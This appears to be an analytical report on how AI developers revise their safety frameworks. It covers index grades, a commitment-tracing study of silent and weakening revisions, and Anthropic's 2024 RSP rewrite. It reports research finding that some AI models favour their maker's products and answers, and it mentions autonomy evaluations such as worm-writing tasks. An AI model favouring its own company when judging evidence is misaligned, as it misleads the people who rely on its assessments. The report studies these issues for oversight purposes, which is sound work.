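The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, publishes the most prominent recent grades in its twice-yearly *AI Safety Index* (2026). For the summer 2026 edition, the institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June from public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. They grouped the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains, one of which is safety frameworks.

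Seven outside experts, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger and the governance researcher Robert Trager, then graded each company in each domain. They used absolute standards and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Safety frameworks, summer 2026 |
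|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ (2.66) | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C (2.28) | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C (2.01) | C |
| Meta | D | D+ (1.32) | C- |
| Z.ai | D | D- (0.88) | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- (0.87) | D- |
| xAI | D | F (0.65) | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F (0.47) | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F (0.33) | F |

In its key findings, the Future of Life Institute says that Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta have "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally as they approach their red lines. It adds that some now make the pledge depend on what competitors do. Reviewers called this a "moving goalpost" and argued that it had undermined safety frameworks "across the board".

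The finding is a firm verdict on four companies, but it does not separate those that weakened a pledge from those that voided one. That distinction matters for Anthropic because Zhu's and Gallagher's descriptions of RSP 3.0 differ on it. The institute's recommendations are more selective. It urges Anthropic to reverse the change made in RSP 3.0 and DeepMind to reverse its "backsliding", but its recommendations for OpenAI and Meta do not mention pausing.

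The grades barely reflect the verdict. Anthropic kept its C+ and has the best grade of the nine for its framework. Meta's overall grade rose. OpenAI's fell, but a rewrite of the Preparedness Framework can't have been the cause, because OpenAI last revised it in April 2025. The fall was also narrow, since OpenAI scored 2.28 and a C+ stands for 2.3 on the institute's scale.

None of this contradicts the written finding, since the pause is only one of many things the reviewers considered. But because the reviewers chose their own weights and the institute withholds their individual grades, outsiders can't work out how much the weaker pledges lowered each company's grade, whereas they can roughly estimate the effect of xAI's clause in SaferAI's study. The evidence that the panel objected to these revisions is in its comments.

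### When the rubric changes

Thirty-five of the 37 indicators in the summer index come from the winter edition. The two new ones cover how companies respond to major safety incidents and how they govern military use of their models. A company's overall grade could now fall for reasons that had no separate indicator in the winter edition. Reviewers criticised Anthropic, for example, over its military work. Both new indicators are in the current harms domain, so the safety-framework grades are easier to compare between editions, provided reviewers weigh the indicators in much the same way each time.

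However, those grades may not be independent of SaferAI's. The four indicators in the framework domain have the same names as SaferAI's four dimensions, and Stelling and colleagues report that the institute's July 2025 index took its ratings for that domain from SaferAI. If both groups find that a framework has declined, they may not have reached that finding independently.

SaferAI made a larger change to its own method. It based its first ratings, in 2024, on all of a company's public documents, but for the 65-criterion study it used more criteria and considered only the frameworks. The difference between a company's 2024 rating and its 2025 score would therefore reflect changes in the test as well as any changes in its promises. Stelling and colleagues instead describe the changes since 2024 in words. They report more discretionary language, such as "may" and "as appropriate", and more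 marginal-risk clauses, which let a developer relax its safeguards when rivals' models already pose similar risks.

Comparing successive versions numerically would require grading the older ones on the current criteria. Of the fifteen versions that Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind have published, SaferAI has scored three: RSP 2.2, PF version 2 and FSF 3.0. Grading the other twelve would require 780 more scores, as many as the study already contains.

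## Tracing each commitment from one version to the next: the method

Zhu chose to trace individual commitments rather than score each version against SaferAI's 65 criteria. For each commitment, Zhu recorded what happened to it and whether a reader would have learned of the change from the company's account of the revision. The coding sheet has 710 rows. Zhu has published it with the framework files and the scripts that calculate every statistic, so a critic can change a code and see how the totals change.

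### The files

The corpus has 43 framework files from the twelve companies that have safety frameworks. Thirty-one are distinct versions, nine are replacements issued without a new version number, and three appear to be Korean-language copies of the framework of Naver, a South Korean internet company. To avoid mistaking a moved commitment for a deleted one, Zhu also looked for nine companion documents to which commitments might have moved. Zhu obtained six; the other three are the withdrawn versions of Anthropic's compliance framework. Like Stelling and colleagues, Zhu left out model cards.

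Thirty-one versions from twelve companies make nineteen consecutive pairs, and Zhu traced twelve of those pairs. Of the pairs traced, Naver's is the least reliable because only an English summary page of the first version is public. Some commitments that look new in the second version may already have been in the first.

The coding sheet covers 536 commitments from the older versions and 173 that first appear in the newer ones. (That makes 709. The odd row is probably in DeepMind's pair from FSF 2.0 to 3.0, where the published counts also disagree by one.)

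### Extracting and sorting the commitments

Zhu's codebook, the written rules for coders, defines a commitment partly by grammar. The company must be the subject of the sentence, and the sentence must contain a verb of commitment or describe a practice in the present tense. Conditional promises count, but definitions, descriptions of risks, other parties' obligations and reports of past evaluations do not.

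Taken literally, the rule would exclude many promises, because companies often write them without naming themselves. For example, one promise in Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) begins "A leading indicator assessment is run on any model". The coders can't have applied the rule literally, since one of Zhu's calibration examples is a DeepMind sentence whose subject is "the safety case". Still, two people extracting commitments from the same framework could produce different lists. Zhu's reliability checks don't cover this step, because the models that re-ran the coding all started from the original list.

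The coder then assigns each commitment to one of nine categories:

| Code | Category | What the commitment governs |
|---|---|---|
| EC1 | Scope of evaluation | Which capabilities or risks the company will evaluate |
| EC2 | Trigger and threshold | When it must evaluate, and what result counts as crossing a threshold |
| EC3 | Method | How it evaluates |
| EC4 | Third-party involvement | Outside evaluation, government access and audits |
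| EC5 | Disclosure | What it will publish about evaluations, to whom and when |
| EC6 | Consequence | What it must do after a given result |
| G | Governance | Who decides and who oversees |
| S | Security | How it protects and contains its models |
| M | Mitigation | Safeguards that don't depend on an evaluation result |

Zhu calls the six EC categories evidentiary because they concern how the company will find out and show whether a model is dangerous. The study reports the other three separately.

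### Finding the counterpart

A commitment's counterpart is the passage in the newer version that falls in the same category and governs the same thing, even if its number, section and wording have changed.

Each row then receives one of six outcomes. A commitment is retained if nothing material changed, strengthened if it now binds the company more, and weakened if it binds the company less. It is removed if it has no counterpart in the newer version, and relocated if it survives only in a companion document or among the framework's recommendations. A commitment in the newer version with no predecessor counts as added.

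The choice between "removed" and "weakened" depends on what the coder accepts as a counterpart in the new version. In 2024 Naver aimed to evaluate its systems every quarter, and promised to do so sooner if a system's performance had increased sixfold. The model that did the first round of coding found no counterpart in version 2.0 and coded the commitment as removed. On a second reading, Zhu accepted the new version's assessments before launch and evaluations afterwards as a counterpart, and changed the code to weakened. Both codes count towards the weakening share, so the correction did not affect it.

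### Testing whether a change is material

A change is material if it alters the commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, the actor, the strength of the obligation, the scope of disclosure, or the consequence.

For strength of obligation, Zhu uses a ladder with four rungs:

1. "must", "will", "commit to", and present-tense statements of practice
2. "intend to", "aim to", "expect to"
3. "may", "could", "consider"
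4. "recommend", "encourage"

A move down the ladder weakens a commitment and a move up strengthens it. Replacing "must" with "will" does neither. The placement of the present tense is the most debatable, since a company that writes "we test every model" could be describing a practice it feels free to drop. Zhu puts such sentences on the top rung because policy documents normally state standing commitments this way. That seems right for these frameworks, but it means a change from "we will test" to "we test" never counts as a change in strength.

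Zhu decided against using the ladder alone because most of the material changes in the corpus are to scope, actor or consequence. For example, a company can keep the word "will" but apply it to fewer models.

Zhu uses a separate rule for lists, based on legal drafting. A list after "including" defines the scope of a promise. If a company promises to test for "dangers including biological weapons and cyberattacks" and later deletes "cyberattacks", the change is material because the old wording guaranteed coverage of everything it named. If the original had said "dangers such as", the same deletion would not be material, because the items were only examples and the promise to test for dangers still stands. Coders can apply this rule consistently, but it assumes that the people who wrote the frameworks chose between the two phrases with some care.

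When a revision strengthens a commitment in one respect and weakens it in another, the coder marks the commitment as weakened and flags the change as mixed. For example, Meta had promised not to release a model externally if evaluations put it at "high" risk. In its 2026 revision, it promises not to deploy such a model externally unless it has strong additional evidence that its safeguards withstand attack and reduce the risk to moderate or lower. The revision removes the flat ban but adds a demanding standard of evidence. Marking mixed changes as weakened tilts the totals towards weakening, but readers can use the flags to recount without them.

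### Checking the company's account

For every material change, the coder checks the company's account of the revision. The change is coded as announced if someone who read only that account would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. It is partly announced if the account identifies the commitment but not the direction or substance of the change, and silent if the account doesn't identify the commitment at all. xAI's revisions had no such account, so they have a separate code.

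The company can name a class of commitments instead of the individual commitment, provided the class is specific enough for a reader to find those commitments in the framework. "The ASL-3 safeguard requirements" would qualify, but a phrase like "refined processes" would not. The change is announced if the company also gives a direction that fits it, and partly announced if the direction is missing or doesn't fit.

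Zhu calculates two silent revision rates from these codes:

strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

OpenAI's 2025 rewrite of the Preparedness Framework had 42 material changes, of which 18 were announced, 14 partly announced and 10 silent:

strict rate = (10 + 14) ÷ 42 = 0.57

lenient rate = 10 ÷ 42 = 0.24

OpenAI's account gave readers no pointer to about a quarter of the changes. For another third, it showed roughly where to look but not what had changed.

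Both rates count additions as material changes. The weakening share leaves them out, because a new commitment has no earlier version to be weaker than:

weakening share = (weakened + removed + relocated) ÷ (weakened + removed + relocated + strengthened)

Zhu gives a 95% interval for each silent revision rate, and for OpenAI's strict rate it runs from 0.42 to 0.71. Because Zhu coded every change in the revision and not a sample, the interval describes the process behind the revision. If OpenAI had rewritten its framework with the same drafting and disclosure habits, the rate could easily have come out ten points higher or lower.

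The rates also depend on how finely the coder divides the text. Suppose a company announces that it has loosened its audit rules but doesn't mention a change to its reporting rules. If the coder treats each set of rules as one commitment, half the changes are silent. If the coder splits the reporting rules into three commitments, three quarters are silent. Zhu therefore recalculated the rates by section, counting a section as announced if the company announced any change in it. The pooled strict rate fell from 0.64 to 0.49.

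Redlined revisions get a rate of zero by definition, because a redline shows every edit. Zhu concedes that this is partly circular, and tested it by tracing RSP 3.0 to 3.1. The redline marked all five material changes, but Anthropic never stated the direction of two of them. If a changelog had left out the direction, those changes would have counted as partly announced. The difference in treatment is defensible, since a redline shows readers both wordings and they can work out the direction, but it means that a redline's zero and a changelog's 0.57 don't measure quite the same thing.

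### One clause from start to finish

In February 2026, Microsoft doubled the interval for reviewing its framework. This change is a good worked example because Zhu has published the row and its history.

In the 2025 version, Microsoft wrote, "Every six months, we will have an explicit discussion" about how the framework might need improving. The company is the subject and the verb is "will", so this commitment is on the top rung. It belongs under governance because it is about maintaining the framework, not evaluating a model.

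The counterpart in Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) is the same sentence in the same section, except that it now begins "At least every twelve months". The actor and the strength of the obligation haven't changed, and neither version of the sentence covers disclosure or consequences. The interval has changed, which presumably counts as a change of trigger, so the change is material. The outcome is "weakened" because Microsoft no longer promises to hold the discussion every six months, though it still can.

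Microsoft writes in its changelog that it is adjusting the interval to fit regulation but doesn't give the direction, so the change is partly announced. Someone who knew that the European code of practice requires an assessment at least every twelve months might guess the direction, but Zhu counts only what a reader could learn from the company's account alone.

The first code for this row was "announced". A model re-ran the coding three times and returned "partly announced" each time, and Zhu changed the code. Microsoft's 21 material changes now divide into 3 announced, 5 partly announced and 13 silent, which gives a strict rate of 0.86. The strict rate would have been 0.81 under the first code. The lenient rate is 0.62 either way.

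A few lines further down, Microsoft changed another promise that is harder to code. In 2025 it wrote that, where appropriate, it would publish updates when it adopted them. It now promises to publish all material revisions within thirty days and adds that, where appropriate, it "may" publish them immediately. A coder who treated this as two commitments would record the deadline as an addition and the change from "will" to "may" as a weakening. Treating it as one commitment would mean coding the whole change as weakened, although most readers would probably prefer the new version.

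### How well the coding held up

The model Claude Fable 5.1 took part in the first pass over all 710 rows. Zhu describes its role as assistance and credits the author with "the first coding decisions", so it isn't entirely clear how they divided the work. Each row came with the passages from both versions, a reason and a confidence grade, which was high for only 271 rows. Zhu then reviewed 244 rows individually, including every material change with a low grade, and accepted the other 466 after spot-checking 45 and making one correction.

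The codebook was still a draft during the first pass. Zhu settled six open questions the next day, added the "partly announced" code and froze the rules on 3 September 2026. The review that followed changed 56 announcement codes, 46 of them from silent to partly announced. The direction of this recoding matters because the reviewer had written the codebook and held the hypothesis. Zhu writes that it "ran against the strict finding", but the formulas don't support this. Recoding a change from silent to partly announced lowers only the lenient rate, while eight other codes went from announced to partly announced, which raises the strict rate.

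Three further checks followed, all of them by Claude models. Zhu measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Krippendorff's own minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667.

| Check | Rows | Material or not | Outcome | Announcement status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
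| Three re-runs, compared with each other | 710 | 0.92 to 0.94 | 0.90 to 0.91 | 0.76 to 0.80 |
| Blind re-coding, compared with Zhu's codes | 249 | 0.43 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, compared with Zhu's codes | 50 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.59 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, compared with Zhu's codes | 50 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.60 |

The announcement column covers only the rows where the coder had to choose between announced, partly announced and silent.

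The model from the first pass coded every row three more times under the final codebook, without seeing any earlier codes. The codes from these runs agreed well with one another but less well with Zhu's codes for announcements, because the model used "partly announced" much more often. After settling on four interpretations of the rules, Zhu reviewed all 249 rows where any run had differed and revised many of the codes.

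Fresh copies of the model then coded the same 249 rows blind. They disagreed with Zhu on 92 rows, and Zhu changed 37 of those. The alpha for materiality was low, at 0.43, mostly because about 93% of the rows were material. Two coders guessing at that rate would disagree on only about 13% of rows. The actual disagreement was 7%, and 1 − 7/13 is about 0.46, close to the observed alpha.

Rereading the disputed rows lowered the lenient rate across all companies from 0.53 to 0.30, but the strict rate only from 0.67 to 0.64. Most of the revised announcement codes changed from silent to partly announced, so the lenient rate depends heavily on how much credit the rules give a vague changelog entry. The re-runs agreed better with Zhu's revised codes, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because Zhu revised them in response to the re-runs.

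Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which had played no part in the earlier rounds, served as second coders on a sample of fifty rows. Both agreed closely with Zhu on materiality and outcome. On announcement status, agreement fell below Krippendorff's minimum for both models, though with only 33 relevant rows the intervals are wide (0.30 to 0.82 for Opus). Nearly all the disagreements were about whether a change was announced or partly announced. When the categories were reduced to silent and not silent, each model matched Zhu on 94% of the rows.

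The effect on the totals was modest. For the sample, the two models' codes give strict rates of 0.52 and 0.55, compared with 0.58 from Zhu's codes, and weakening shares of 0.78 and 0.77, compared with 0.85. Zhu's figures are the highest on both measures, so the published rates may be a few points too high, though a weakening share of 0.77 would still be a large majority.

### Claude as the coder

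No human coded any of the rows independently of Zhu, who calls this the study's most consequential limitation. Models tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured this with ten models judging which of two answers was better. Their errors overlapped so much that a unanimous verdict provided only about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges would. Using models from different families did not remove the overlap. Policy coding is a different task, but Zhu's model coders all came from one family, and the three re-runs used a single model.

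Human coders wouldn't necessarily settle the disputed rows. As *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) points out, when a model and a person disagree, either could be wrong, or the text and the coding rule could allow more than one defensible answer. The border between "announced" and "partly announced" seems to allow more than one. Human coders would be more useful for testing whether all the Claude models had misread the same clauses.

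There is also a conflict of interest that Zhu doesn't discuss. Anthropic makes Claude, and two of the twelve traced pairs are versions of Anthropic's own policy. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) had 21 models from seven companies discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. The Anthropic models' responses were slightly more favorable to Anthropic than to its rivals, by 0.047 on a scale where 1 would be total partiality (95% interval 0.031 to 0.064). Of the Anthropic models tested, the newest was the least partial.

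Finke and Casper found no such partiality when models graded other models' answers, but they did not tell the graders which company's model had written each answer, whereas Zhu's coders could see whose policy they were reading. An experiment in *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) is a closer parallel. The researchers gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sets of four answers to maths questions and asked it to pick the best. One model had written all the answers, but each carried a randomly assigned label naming a supposed author. Claude Code picked the answer labelled as an older Claude model's 37% of the time and the one labelled as GPT-4o's, an OpenAI model, 26% of the time. In a similar test with general questions, the bias disappeared when the researchers told the agent to load only the columns it needed for a fair assessment.

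If Zhu's coders had a bias of this kind, they would have missed some of Anthropic's weakenings or too readily classified them as announced. They still coded most of the changes to Anthropic's existing commitments as weakenings, so such a bias is unlikely to undermine the finding that Anthropic loosened its policy. It could more easily affect comparisons between Anthropic and other companies, because even a small bias could change a close ranking.

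Hiding the company's name from the coders would be difficult, since terms like "ASL-3" identify Anthropic. Adding a coder from another company would be easier, and Finke and Casper advise researchers working on politically sensitive material to use AI systems from more than one company or not to use AI. Zhu has published the fifty-row sample with its instructions, so anyone could have a person or another company's model code it.

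## What the commitment tracing found

Zhu traced twelve revisions, eight of which came with an account from the company. The other four are xAI's. Zhu found that the companies fully announced 140 of the 392 material changes in those eight revisions. For another 134, they identified the commitment, or the group it belonged to, without saying how it had changed. They didn't mention the remaining 118.

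On the strict reading, which counts vague mentions as silent, 64% of the changes were silent (252 of 392, 95% interval 59 to 69%). On the lenient reading, 30% were (95% interval 26 to 35%). The rates were slightly lower for Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, at 61% and 24% of the 266 changes in their five traced revisions.

On the strict reading, changes to governance were most often silent, at 78%, and changes to the scope of evaluations least often, at 46%. Changes to what a company must do after a dangerous result, arguably the most important part of a framework, were silent 53% of the time. Zhu did not test whether these differences could be due to chance.

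Counting by section instead of by commitment gives 170 units and lowers the rates to 49% strict and 20% lenient. Part of the drop occurs because one announced change keeps a section from counting as silent, even if the company never mentioned the others. When Zhu instead counted a section as silent if more than half of its changes were silent, the strict rate was 58%. The 64% figure is more useful to a reader who relies on one particular promise, and the section figures to someone deciding which parts of a new version to reread.

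Zhu has no comparable figures for other regulated standards, so it is unclear whether 64% is unusually high.

### What happened to the old commitments

Zhu counts 306 material changes to existing commitments across all twelve revisions, including xAI's. Of these, 230 (75%, interval 70 to 80%) weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. The study's figures for the individual revisions add up to 307, but the share is still 75%.

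Weakenings were the majority in nine of the twelve revisions. If any one company is left out, the overall share of weakenings is between 67% and 78%. It is lowest without Anthropic, whose two rewrites contain 103 of the 230 weakenings. Weighting the twelve revisions equally, so that long documents don't dominate, gives about 69%. Excluding the 54 mixed changes, which Zhu codes as weakenings, gives 70%.

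Leaving new commitments out of the weakening share makes a bigger difference. Companies added 173, and if every addition counted as a strengthening, weakenings would make up 48% of material changes. That would be too generous, because new clauses about what a company "may" do also count as additions. But when a company replaces one kind of safeguard with another, the weakening share counts only the loss. The 75% therefore describes changes to existing commitments, and a framework with a high weakening share could still be stricter overall.

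Other analysts had already reported a drift in this direction. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling and colleagues write that some commitments appear to have weakened "without clear justification", and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers were harsher. Axios cautions in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share strong concerns about advanced AI. Zhu's count also depends on contestable rules, but a sceptic can change a rule and recount.

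### Whether companies are quieter about weakenings

Zhu also asked whether a change's direction affected how visible it was. The table breaks down the 392 changes that had an account.

| Change to the commitment | Announced | Partly announced | Silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened, removed or relocated | 57 (30%) | 69 (37%) | 61 (33%) | 187 |
| Strengthened | 26 (48%) | 12 (22%) | 16 (30%) | 54 |
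| Added | 57 (38%) | 53 (35%) | 41 (27%) | 151 |

On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. If weakenings and strengthenings were equally likely to be silent, a gap at least this large would occur about 2% of the time (p = 0.022). On the lenient reading, the figures were 33% and 30%, and the gap could easily be chance (p = 0.74).

Companies were about as likely to leave out any mention of a strengthened commitment as of a weakened one. They differed in how clearly they described the changes they did mention. For example, DeepMind reported that it had "sharpened" its capability levels in a revision that removed a numerical benchmark from one of them. A reader would know to check the capability levels but would probably expect them to be stricter.

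Zhu's coding rules contribute to this pattern. If a company describes a group of changes as improvements, the strengthenings in that group count as announced and the weakenings as only partly announced. The gap therefore partly reflects how often companies present a mixed set of changes as progress. That can mislead readers, but it is less serious than leaving the weakenings out.

The p-value also overstates the strength of the evidence for the gap. That evidence depends on the distinction between "announced" and "partly announced", on which Zhu's coders agreed least. The test also treats every change as independent, although changes in the same revision share an account. Zhu relies on this kind of test here, but rejects it as the main test for comparing forms of account because it overstates precision.

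Zhu also compared weakenings with strengthenings within each revision and found the same pattern in seven of the eight. Four of those seven revisions have at most four strengthenings, and in each of these, recoding one strengthening from announced to partly announced would reverse the result.

Much of the gap comes from DeepMind, which fully announced 11 of its 17 strengthenings and none of its 23 weakenings. Without DeepMind's two revisions, Zhu's counts give strict rates of 65% for weakenings and 59% for strengthenings, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Zhu tested whether the finding on the share of weakenings held when each company was left out, but does not appear to have done the same for visibility. The asymmetry looks real for DeepMind, but there is too little evidence to tell whether it exists at the other companies.

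### Narratives, changelogs and the number of items

The share of silent changes differed less than Zhu had expected between revisions that companies explained in a narrative and those they explained in an itemised changelog. On the strict reading, it was 70% with a narrative (99 of 142) and 61% with a changelog (153 of 250).

That gap is based on only eight accounts, three narrative and five itemised. To see how easily it could arise by chance, Zhu recalculated it for all 56 ways of labelling three of the eight accounts "narrative". About one labelling in eight produced a gap at least as large as the observed one (p = 0.13). Before Zhu re-examined the disputed codes, a test on individual changes had given p = 0.041, so an analyst who stopped there could have reported that changelogs work better.

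Companies also choose which form to use. Anthropic wrote a narrative for its largest rewrite, where a complete list would have taken the most work. Even a clear difference between the forms might therefore have reflected the kinds of revision companies choose to narrate.

Longer accounts were not much more informative. Anthropic's account of RSP 3.0 has more than 14,000 words and left 67% of the changes silent on the strict reading. DeepMind's account of FSF 3.1 has 358 words and left 48% silent, the lowest rate of the eight. Zhu found that the rank correlation between the strict rate and word count was −0.24, and between the strict rate and the number of separate items it was −0.58. A correlation of −1 would mean that the rate always fell as the account grew.

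Zhu takes this as a sign that itemising changes helps more than writing at length. That is plausible, since a separate entry for each change leaves less room for vagueness, but these correlations only weakly support it. With eight accounts, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.74 in either direction to pass the usual significance test. The three narratives have three items each and the changelogs have six to twelve, so comparing accounts by item count is largely the same as comparing narratives with changelogs. When Zhu divided the number of items by the number of changes each account had to cover, the correlation shrank to −0.13.

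What a company writes in each changelog item matters at least as much as the number of items. OpenAI's and Microsoft's changelogs both have one item for every 3.5 changes, but OpenAI's strict rate was 57% and Microsoft's was 86%.

### Structural secrecy and decoupling

Zhu considers two explanations from the sociology of organisations. One, structural secrecy, comes from Diane Vaughan's study of the fatal 1986 launch of the space shuttle Challenger. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes structural secrecy as a side effect of dividing up work and reporting through a hierarchy. Information in one part of an organisation never reaches the people who could act on it, even if nobody hides it.

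On this explanation, the people who write the changelog for a framework revision describe the changes they set out to make. A security team might cut a sentence about audits while tidying its section, and the person drafting the announcement might never notice. This would explain why companies so often name a theme and omit the individual commitments under it. Zhu thinks it would not explain why weakenings are harder to see than strengthenings.

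Zhu thinks decoupling fits that asymmetry better. Decoupled organisations keep the formal structure they show outsiders separate from what they actually do, so one would expect them to publicise a new safeguard and say less about one they had relaxed. John Meyer and Brian Rowan described decoupling in 1977, and Nils Brunsson developed a related idea of organised hypocrisy in 1989.

The two explanations are harder to tell apart than this suggests. Suppose a company sets out to introduce a new reporting system and loosens several older commitments along the way. Its staff would naturally write about the system they had been working on, and structural secrecy alone would then make the weakenings less visible. Zhu allows for something similar, noting that changelog writers may simply champion the new instruments. Because most of the asymmetry comes from one company, there may also be little for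 decoupling to explain.

Neither explanation establishes intent, and Zhu doesn't claim otherwise. The study compares published texts, and the same omission could result from deliberate concealment, an oversight or a belief that the change was trivial. Drafts or interviews with the people who wrote the accounts might show which, but Zhu had neither. Zhu writes that the paper's main risk of harm is that readers will mistake silence for concealment.

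Why companies weaken commitments in the first place is a separate question. Barkett and colleagues argue that AI companies may be drifting towards lower standards as each release without a disaster makes the next one easier to approve. They concede that revision histories would look much the same if companies were learning from experience. Their suggested test is to check whether revisions follow new safety information, which would point to learning, or competitive events, which would point to drift. Zhu's coding sheet supplies the directions of change for such a test, but someone would still have to match the revisions with events. (The two projects are not entirely separate, since Zhu thanks Barkett for early discussions.)

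### The proposal to list every change

Zhu wants the law to require companies to list every material change to a commitment, with the direction of each change, in a form that readers can check against the text. The existing duties in California and the European Union require less than this. When a company describes its changes only by theme, an auditor who checks the company against its current framework accepts every undisclosed change as part of the new baseline.

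In the 2 March 2026 changelog entry for its Frontier Compliance Framework, for example, Anthropic wrote that it had revised its risk tiers in all four risk categories "to better align with our evolving threat models". It didn't say whether the tiers became stricter, which an enumeration of the changes would have had to show, and outsiders can't check because Anthropic has withdrawn the earlier text.

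Zhu also points out that the strict rate of silence did not fall after California's law took effect in January 2026. It was 60% for the three earlier accounts and 67% for the five later ones. Zhu accepts that this is weak evidence, because the two groups contain different companies. Anthropic and DeepMind each have a revision in both periods, and Anthropic's rate rose while DeepMind's fell.

The duty looks feasible, since Anthropic has already published redlines for five of its eight revisions. (METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of the RSP, which confirms eight revisions, not the seven in Zhu's text.) The European AI Office could calculate silent revision rates itself, because companies that sign the European code must already send the Office their updates.

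No company or outside researcher appears to have published a reply to the proposal by early December 2026. Zhu writes that a redline would satisfy the duty "mechanically", but the duty includes stating the direction of each change, which a redline doesn't do. In the redline for RSP 3.1, readers had to read through 15 blocks of edits, six of them editorial, to find the five material changes. Zhu recognises that a company could comply by marking every edit and flagging none of the important ones. Requiring both a redline and a labelled list would deal with this.

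The labels would also be a problem, because the company would assign them. Under Zhu's rules, every mixed change counts as a weakening, but a company would have good reason to call it a strengthening or immaterial. A regulator would need someone to check the labels, though an outsider could at least dispute a published one.

A more basic objection is that requiring companies to list their weakenings would not stop the loosening Gallagher describes, or provide the minimum standards or independent checks she thinks the law lacks. Anthropic, for example, gave up its unconditional pause commitment while explaining at length why. The Californian law also caps penalties at $1 million per violation, which Gallagher considers too little to deter companies of this size. And the duty might apply only to Anthropic's compliance framework, not to the RSP.

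Barkett and colleagues doubt that new rules alone are enough, because organisations can drift towards failure while following every procedure. They would add outside evaluators who don't depend on the companies for money or access and who can publish what they find. Their model is the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents independently of the aviation regulator and the industry.

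Enumeration could also discourage specific promises. A company that commits to quarterly tests must report a weakening if it moves to yearly ones, while a company that promises "regular" tests can make the same change without reporting it. Companies that expected to revise often would therefore have a reason to write vaguely. Minimum standards for frameworks' contents would limit this, but lawmakers would then have to decide what companies should promise, which Zhu's proposal avoids.

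## Anthropic's 2024 rewrite, version 1.0 to 2.0

Anthropic was the first of the three developers to revise its framework, publishing RSP 2.0 on 15 October 2024, thirteen months after the original. Outside readers soon disagreed about it. In the AI Lab Watch post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (2024) and its comments, Stein-Perlman judged some clauses weaker and others about as strong as before. SaferAI called the update a step backwards and cut its rating of Anthropic from 2.2 to 1.9 out of 5. In 2026, Zhu compared the two versions and coded 47 commitments as weakened and 10 as strengthened.

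SaferAI cut Anthropic's rating because it objected to thresholds that Anthropic rewrote in 2024. Some websites mistakenly link the cut to RSP 3.0, but SaferAI was scoring companies in percentages by the time that version appeared.

Anthropic presented the revision as making the policy more flexible. *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) says the company was keeping its "core commitment" not to train or deploy models without safeguards that keep risk acceptable. The version posted to the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, also reviews the policy's first year. Anthropic had fallen short of the letter of the policy a few times, for example by finishing a set of evaluations three days late. Anthropic concluded that the policy needed more flexibility and that the company had to track its compliance better.

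The table gives the labels. Dashes mark clauses that an analyst did not single out.

| Clause | Stein-Perlman | SaferAI | Zhu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy threshold | Weaker | Vaguer | – |
| Weapons threshold | Mostly not weaker | – | – |
| Evaluation interval | Weaker, but fine for now | – | – |
| ASL-3 deployment safeguards | Weaker | Diluted | – |
| ASL-3 security | Not weaker; both versions vague | Diluted | – |
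| Exception for reckless rivals | Fine in principle; wanted changes | – | – |
| Pause sentence | – | – | Weakened, silent |
| Whole revision | Vaguer | Weaker and vaguer | 47 weakened, 10 strengthened, 22 added |

### The autonomy threshold

Under RSP 1.0, a model needed ASL-3 protections if it showed "early signs of autonomous self-replication ability", which Anthropic defined as a "50% aggregate success rate" on five tasks listed in an appendix. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries. One task was to write a worm that would spread to poorly protected machines, and another was to fine-tune an open-source language model to insult anyone who asked when its birthday was. Anthropic chose tasks that would take a human expert two to eight hours.

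In RSP 2.0, this level of ability is only a "checkpoint". When a model reaches it, Anthropic promises further testing and aims to have met the ASL-3 Security Standard, or be close to meeting it. The threshold that requires the standard is now the ability to "fully automate the work of an entry-level remote-only Researcher at ...", or to speed up AI progress dramatically.

Anthropic measures that progress in effective compute, which expresses an improvement in a model as the increase in training compute that would have produced it. It estimated that between 2018 and 2024 effective compute grew 4.2-fold a year from extra computing power, 2.8-fold from better algorithms and 3-fold from improvements made after training:

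4.2 × 2.8 × 3 ≈ 35 times a year

A model crosses the threshold if it causes two years of such progress in one year. At a 35-fold increase per year, that would be a 1,225-fold increase (35²), which Anthropic rounds to about 1,000.

Stein-Perlman called this threshold "much higher" than the old one and therefore weaker. He also thought it was harder to reach than it looks. If computing power kept growing 4.2-fold a year, the other two sources would have to supply a factor of about 290 instead of the usual 8.4, which would require progress at 2.7 times their normal rate rather than twice. Effective compute is also hard to measure, since researchers have to infer it from noisy benchmark results.

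Anthropic said in its changelog that it no longer believed the old capabilities, at the levels it had first considered, would need ASL-3 protection. It gave no evidence, and a reader on LessWrong complained that such a large change deserved a proper explanation. The new threshold is stricter in one respect, because Anthropic expects a model that crosses it to need protection against theft by states and a strong case about the risk that the model pursues its own goals. However, the only firm requirement is the ASL-3 Security Standard.

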